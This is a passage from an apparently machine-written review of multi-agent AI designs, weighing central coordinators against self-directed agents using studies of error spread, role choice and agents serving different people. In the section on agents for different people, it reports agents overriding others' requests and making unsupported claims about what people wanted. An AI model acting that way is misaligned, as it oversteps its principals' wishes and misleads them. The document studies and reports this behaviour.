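Here β is the chance that one believer convinces an agent in a single round. In teams where everybody reads everybody else's messages, β was about 0.37, so nine believers convince an agent 98% of the time. In teams with a central agent, β was about 0.67, so a worker who hears the claim only from the centre has an 89% chance of believing it after two rounds. Agents almost never gave the claim up, and in the fitted model the chance of dropping it in a given round was at most 2.5%.

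These conditions were harsh because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions, so an ordinary miscalculation might spread less. Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. They base this on the finding that a correction at the sixth step came after 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 1.0 for a correction at the second step. That measure would rise with any delay, so it shows that late corrections leave more to clean up, not that the agents resist them.

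In the shop example, the coordinator catches 80% of the agents' mistakes and makes one of its own on 5% of evenings. We now assume that the coordinator's mistakes harm all ten services.

| | Ten agents, no checking | With the coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenings with at least one service harmed | 40% | 14% |
| Evenings with all ten harmed | Almost never | 5% |
| Services harmed per evening, on average | 0.50 | 0.60 |

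The coordinator prevents most of the bad evenings but makes the remaining ones much worse, and on average slightly more services are harmed. It is the better choice for a shop where one broken service stops customers from buying. If the services can cover for one another, ten small, separate failures are easier to tolerate than one large one.

A centre that posts limits can also spread errors, as happened with Google's blank policy, but the owner can release limits in stages. A coordinator usually has to send its orders at once during a rush. In either case, a person or system outside the centre should check what it sends out.

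### Settings between central and decentralised

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin et al., 2026) tested fifteen settings on a scale from 0 to 1. All used the same five agents and one model, Qwen3-Next-80B. At 0, a central planner receives the whole question, chooses agents to work on it, reviews their results and can have work redone. At 1, the question goes to one of the agents, which can answer it, split it or pass it on.

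At settings between the two extremes, a program breaks the question into pieces and sends each piece at random to the central planner or to the self-directed agents. The pieces are small at settings up to 0.5 and larger above that. Within each of those ranges, a higher setting sends more of the pieces to the self-directed agents.

| Questions | Setting 0, central | Setting 1, self-directed | Best setting in between | Pieces meant for self-directed agents at that setting |
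| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% | Nearly all |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% | A fifth |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% | All |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | Half, or nearly none (a tie) |
| RBench-T, graduate-level questions | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% | Nearly none |
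| SMFR | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% | Nearly none |

An intermediate setting did best in five of the six cases, but this isn't strong support for compromise because thirteen of the fifteen settings were intermediate. If all fifteen had been equally good, an intermediate setting would have done best by chance in about five cases out of six.

Some of the gains, such as the rise from 56% to 73% on RBench-T, are too large to be luck, but they don't show that mixing the two kinds of direction helps. In three of the five cases, nearly every piece of a question got the same kind of direction. Peng and colleagues note this for MMLU-Pro and SMFR, and suggest that breaking the questions into pieces may account for part of the improvement.

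Their figures for the lowest settings support this. At 0.0001, the central planner still handles almost everything, but it receives the question in small pieces instead of whole. Its score rose from 21.7% to 75.0% on BBH and from 24.3% to 41.1% on SMFR, but barely changed on AIME. The lowest setting also changed how the program put the final answer together, so the smaller pieces may not explain all of the improvement. Still, an owner who compares a coordinator with self-directed agents should divide the work in the same way for both, because a difference in the division could decide the result.

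Peng and colleagues also found that results varied more from run to run when the pieces were larger. An agent with a larger piece makes more choices, so a small early difference can lead to a very different result. An average would not show this drawback of giving agents more freedom, so the shop's owner should look at the worst evenings under each design as well as the typical ones.

### When agents choose their own roles

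Dochkina's main experiment addresses the question of orders more directly. In one arrangement, a coordinator reads the task and gives every other agent a role, and they all work at the same time. In another, called Sequential, the agents work one after another in a fixed order. Each sees what the earlier agents have finished, then picks its own role or decides it has nothing to add.

Sequential scored higher with all three models when 16 agents worked on multi-stage tasks, such as planning a change to a company's security. An AI judge gave the scores on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

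| Model | Coordinator assigns roles | Agents choose roles in turn | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.767 | 0.875 | +14.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.738 | 0.829 | +12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 0.713 | 0.800 | +12.2% |

Dochkina attributes the Sequential agents' advantage to the combination of a fixed order and a free choice of role. But these agents could also read finished work, which the coordinator's agents could not. A pilot with eight agents suggests that this information mattered more than the free choice of role. Agents scored 0.503 when they chose their roles all at once, knowing only what each had done on previous tasks, and 0.510 when they announced their intentions first. Both scores are below the coordinator's 0.640. Only the agents that could see finished work beat the coordinator, with 0.724.

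Dochkina also compares fixed roles with free choice more directly. With eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when the agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. GLM-5 did worse when its agents chose, scoring 0.519 compared with 0.574 for fixed roles. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organising themselves. For example, GLM-5 agents seldom stepped back from a task, while Claude agents did so 8.6% of the time.

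It is weak evidence for a general threshold, since it rests on two models and the stronger one gained only 3.5%. GLM-5 also did better under Sequential than under the coordinator, so a weaker model doesn't always need someone to assign its role. The tasks were also synthetic, and no person checked the judge's scores. The safest lesson for the shop is to let agents see one another's finished work, whoever decides what they do. That takes time, because sixteen agents working in turn need sixteen steps, and the shop can't always wait during a rush.

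*Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* describes an Anthropic test that varied little except the instructions. Groups of agents had to build a text-based fantasy game under one of three prompts. The first told the agents to form teams as they liked, the second suggested teams such as programming, art and playtesting, and the third made one agent the chief executive, whose instructions the others had to follow. According to 一水, even an "AI CEO" couldn't control the disorder when the agents' tasks depended on one another.

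This counts against the idea that a coordinator can fix badly divided work, but it isn't evidence for leaving agents to themselves. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear results, and that they struggle as equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A well-written constraint may help, since the checkout agent can learn from it what to expect from the stock agent, much as it would from a tool's description.

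None of these experiments compares orders with limits while keeping the coordinator and its information the same. The 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem didn't include that comparison either. An owner who ran both the orders and live-limits versions of the shop would be testing a question that the published work leaves open.

### When the agents serve different people

All ten of the shop's agents work for one owner. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each work for a different person but share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. They built four simulated environments and tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents stalled as the teams grew, overrode other people's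 requests, or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

The remedies differed between environments. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped. A leader is a step towards central command, while a priority is part of a constraint, so this result supports combining the two. When a budget is shared, somebody has to decide who gets less, and agents that each represent one person have no obvious way to agree on that.

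For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked the agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. This rescued more of the failed orders than running them again. The comparison matters because some failures are bad luck and would disappear on a retry. The rule did not specify what any agent should order. Like the shop's rule about recent backups, it is a constraint enforced by a runtime check, and it removed one cause of failure by stopping agents from acting before they knew what the others wanted.

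That makes it some of the most direct evidence that an enforced condition can improve how agents work together. It doesn't show that the condition works better than a command, because a coordinator could also have collected everyone's wishes and placed the order. The single agent that served everybody did roughly that and outperformed the separate agents. A single agent may be the better choice if it can legitimately act for everyone involved.

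*Worse Together* reports that running its 74 published scenarios once with a team of Claude Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and that running every arrangement of the team one after another takes about 370 hours. The outcome results are fairly solid because programs scored them from the logs. But Claude models judged whether agents had made things up or acted without consent, and nobody compared those judgements with people's.

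### Which tasks favour which design

The table summarizes these results. "Moderate" means a controlled experiment with several models or programs, and "weak" means a single narrow comparison, a result without a matched alternative, or calculation alone. No row has strong evidence, and most of the experiments used models that are now outdated.

| Feature of the task | Design it favours | Evidence |
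| --- | --- | --- |
| The parts don't depend on one another | A team, with someone to check and combine the results | Moderate. Large gains in financial analysis with nine models, but little or none in web research |
| Each step depends on the one before | One agent | Moderate. All four kinds of team did worse at planning in Minecraft, with a fixed budget |
| One agent already does it well | One agent, perhaps with more time to think | Moderate. Most matched comparisons agree, but discussion helped slightly with office tasks |
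| Mistakes mostly start with individual agents | A check before results are combined, by a coordinator or a program | Moderate. Kim and colleagues and Xie and colleagues agree |
| A mistake at the centre would be very costly | Agents that don't all act on the centre's word at once, and a separate check on the centre | Moderate for the danger, from errors planted in two programs. Weak for the remedy |
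| Agents can wait for one another's finished work | A fixed order, with roles the agents choose | Moderate. Three models gained, on synthetic tasks with an AI judge |
| The model is weak at judging its own abilities | Assigned roles | Weak. One model in one comparison |
| Agents for different people share a budget | A leader and stated priorities | Weak. One simulated environment |
| Agents tend to act before they know what others need | A condition they must meet first, with a program to enforce it | Weak. It beat a simple retry in one simulated environment |
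| The work must continue if the centre fails | Limits that each agent stores locally | Weak. Calculation and past outages, without a matched test |
| Agents know things that the centre can't see in time | Limits instead of orders | Weak. Good arguments, but no experiment that changes only the form of direction |
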